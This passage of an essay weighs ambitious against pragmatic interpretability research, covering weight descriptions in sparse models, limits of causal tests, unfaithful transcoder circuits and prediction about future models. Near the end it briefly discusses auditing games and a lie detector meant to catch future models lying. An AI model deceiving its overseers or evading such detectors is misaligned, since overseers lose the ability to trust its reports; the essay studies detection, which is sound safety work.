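The comparison clearly favours sparse models, and their relative advantage is larger on the stricter test. For the dense models, the first column alone would have been misleading. The absolute rates are less reliable, because using a different language model to write the descriptions changed them by up to about 30 percentage points, although the order of the models stayed the same.

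Even in the best model, about 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable description of this kind. Some may have a good explanation that a short program can't express, because the programs mostly check a token and its neighbours. Even a weight that passes is far from fully understood, because its description covers when the weight matters but not what it computes. All the new text also came from the same kind of source, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim leave open whether the descriptions hold under distribution shift, the question Joshi and colleagues put to the pragmatists.

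### Is full understanding possible?

Another commenter on Gao's post doubts that anyone could understand a large model completely, because a capable model absorbs much of the world's detail and no person could hold it all in mind. Asking only that a person can answer any particular question about the model, given enough time, doesn't avoid this problem. To be certain of the answer, she would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it, so she would still need to know about everything else.

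One could settle for good arguments instead of certainty. The commenter used to be more hopeful about this, but thinks that self-repair and components that work against the right answer make it difficult in practice. The commenter also asks how ambitious interpretability differs from the pragmatic kind if partial understanding is acceptable. Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible, but defends trying for it because success would be extremely valuable. That is a reason for some people to attempt it, but it doesn't provide a standard for judging current tools.

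Google DeepMind holds that partial understanding is often enough. It thinks networks contain some clear structure that accounts for the main features of their behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Researchers have mostly succeeded with the clear structure, and the team is content with strategies that ignore the rest or limit the harm it can do. This is reasonable for explaining why a model usually does something, but riskier for ruling out rare failures, which could easily come from the messy part.

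### Causal tests also use samples

The identifiability argument also applies to causal tests, because researchers run them on a limited set of inputs. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that a common gap between claims and evidence is assuming that a mechanism found on some prompts will operate on others. The tested prompts are a proxy for all the inputs the model will receive, and a circuit can reproduce the model's answer to every tested prompt for reasons that don't hold on other inputs.

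Testing more inputs doesn't always solve the problem, because a wrong explanation can match the model's behaviour on all of them. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows this for the kind of substitute network that Anthropic uses to trace circuits in its Claude models. In a small logical network whose mechanism the researchers knew, the substitute could turn a computation with several steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts. Similarly, an explanation might show a model going straight from "Dallas" to "Austin" when the model actually computes "Texas" first. The explanation would give the right answer, but it would omit the middle step, so it couldn't help anyone who wanted to intervene there.

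A mathematician commenting on Gao's post raises the further possibility that researchers could find a correct explanation for each small region of a model's inputs but no single explanation that covers every region. If so, they would always have to state which inputs an explanation applies to, much as they do for the result of a practical test.

Causal methods still have one advantage over practical tests. A practical test measures how often a tool succeeded on the cases somebody tried, while a mechanism such as the average in the bracket circuit also lets a researcher predict what will happen in cases nobody has tried. Those predictions may be wrong, but she can check them and use them to decide where to look.

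### Predicting what future models will do

This advantage matters most when the goal concerns future models, though neither side has fully answered the other on this point. Gao expects those models to differ greatly from current ones, and concludes that we need to know why safety methods work. Google DeepMind replies that the first dangerous systems will probably resemble today's language models if they arrive soon. If they don't, much of what interpretability researchers learn about current networks won't carry over either. This is a good reply to anyone who treats a circuit in a small Python model as knowledge about future AI, but it doesn't justify relying on a proxy score, which would be out of date for the same reason.

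Results so far support some caution about proxies. The tools that helped in auditing games added nothing in CHIVE, although both tests use current models and are supposed to measure insight into a model's behaviour. The pragmatists can fairly say that a second practical test revealed this discrepancy. Causal scores have no better record of predicting which tools will be useful, and they vary with the choice of ablation.

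Practical work can also depend on a causal claim, as it did when Anthropic steered Sonnet 4.5. But Anthropic could test that claim with controls for particular rival explanations, without understanding the whole model.

A researcher could try to do the same for a lie detector meant for future models. She can measure how well it catches lies with and without admissions today, but she can't know how many future lies will contain an admission or what other differences will matter by then. If she could explain how the detector works, she would know which differences to worry about, but not how common they will be.
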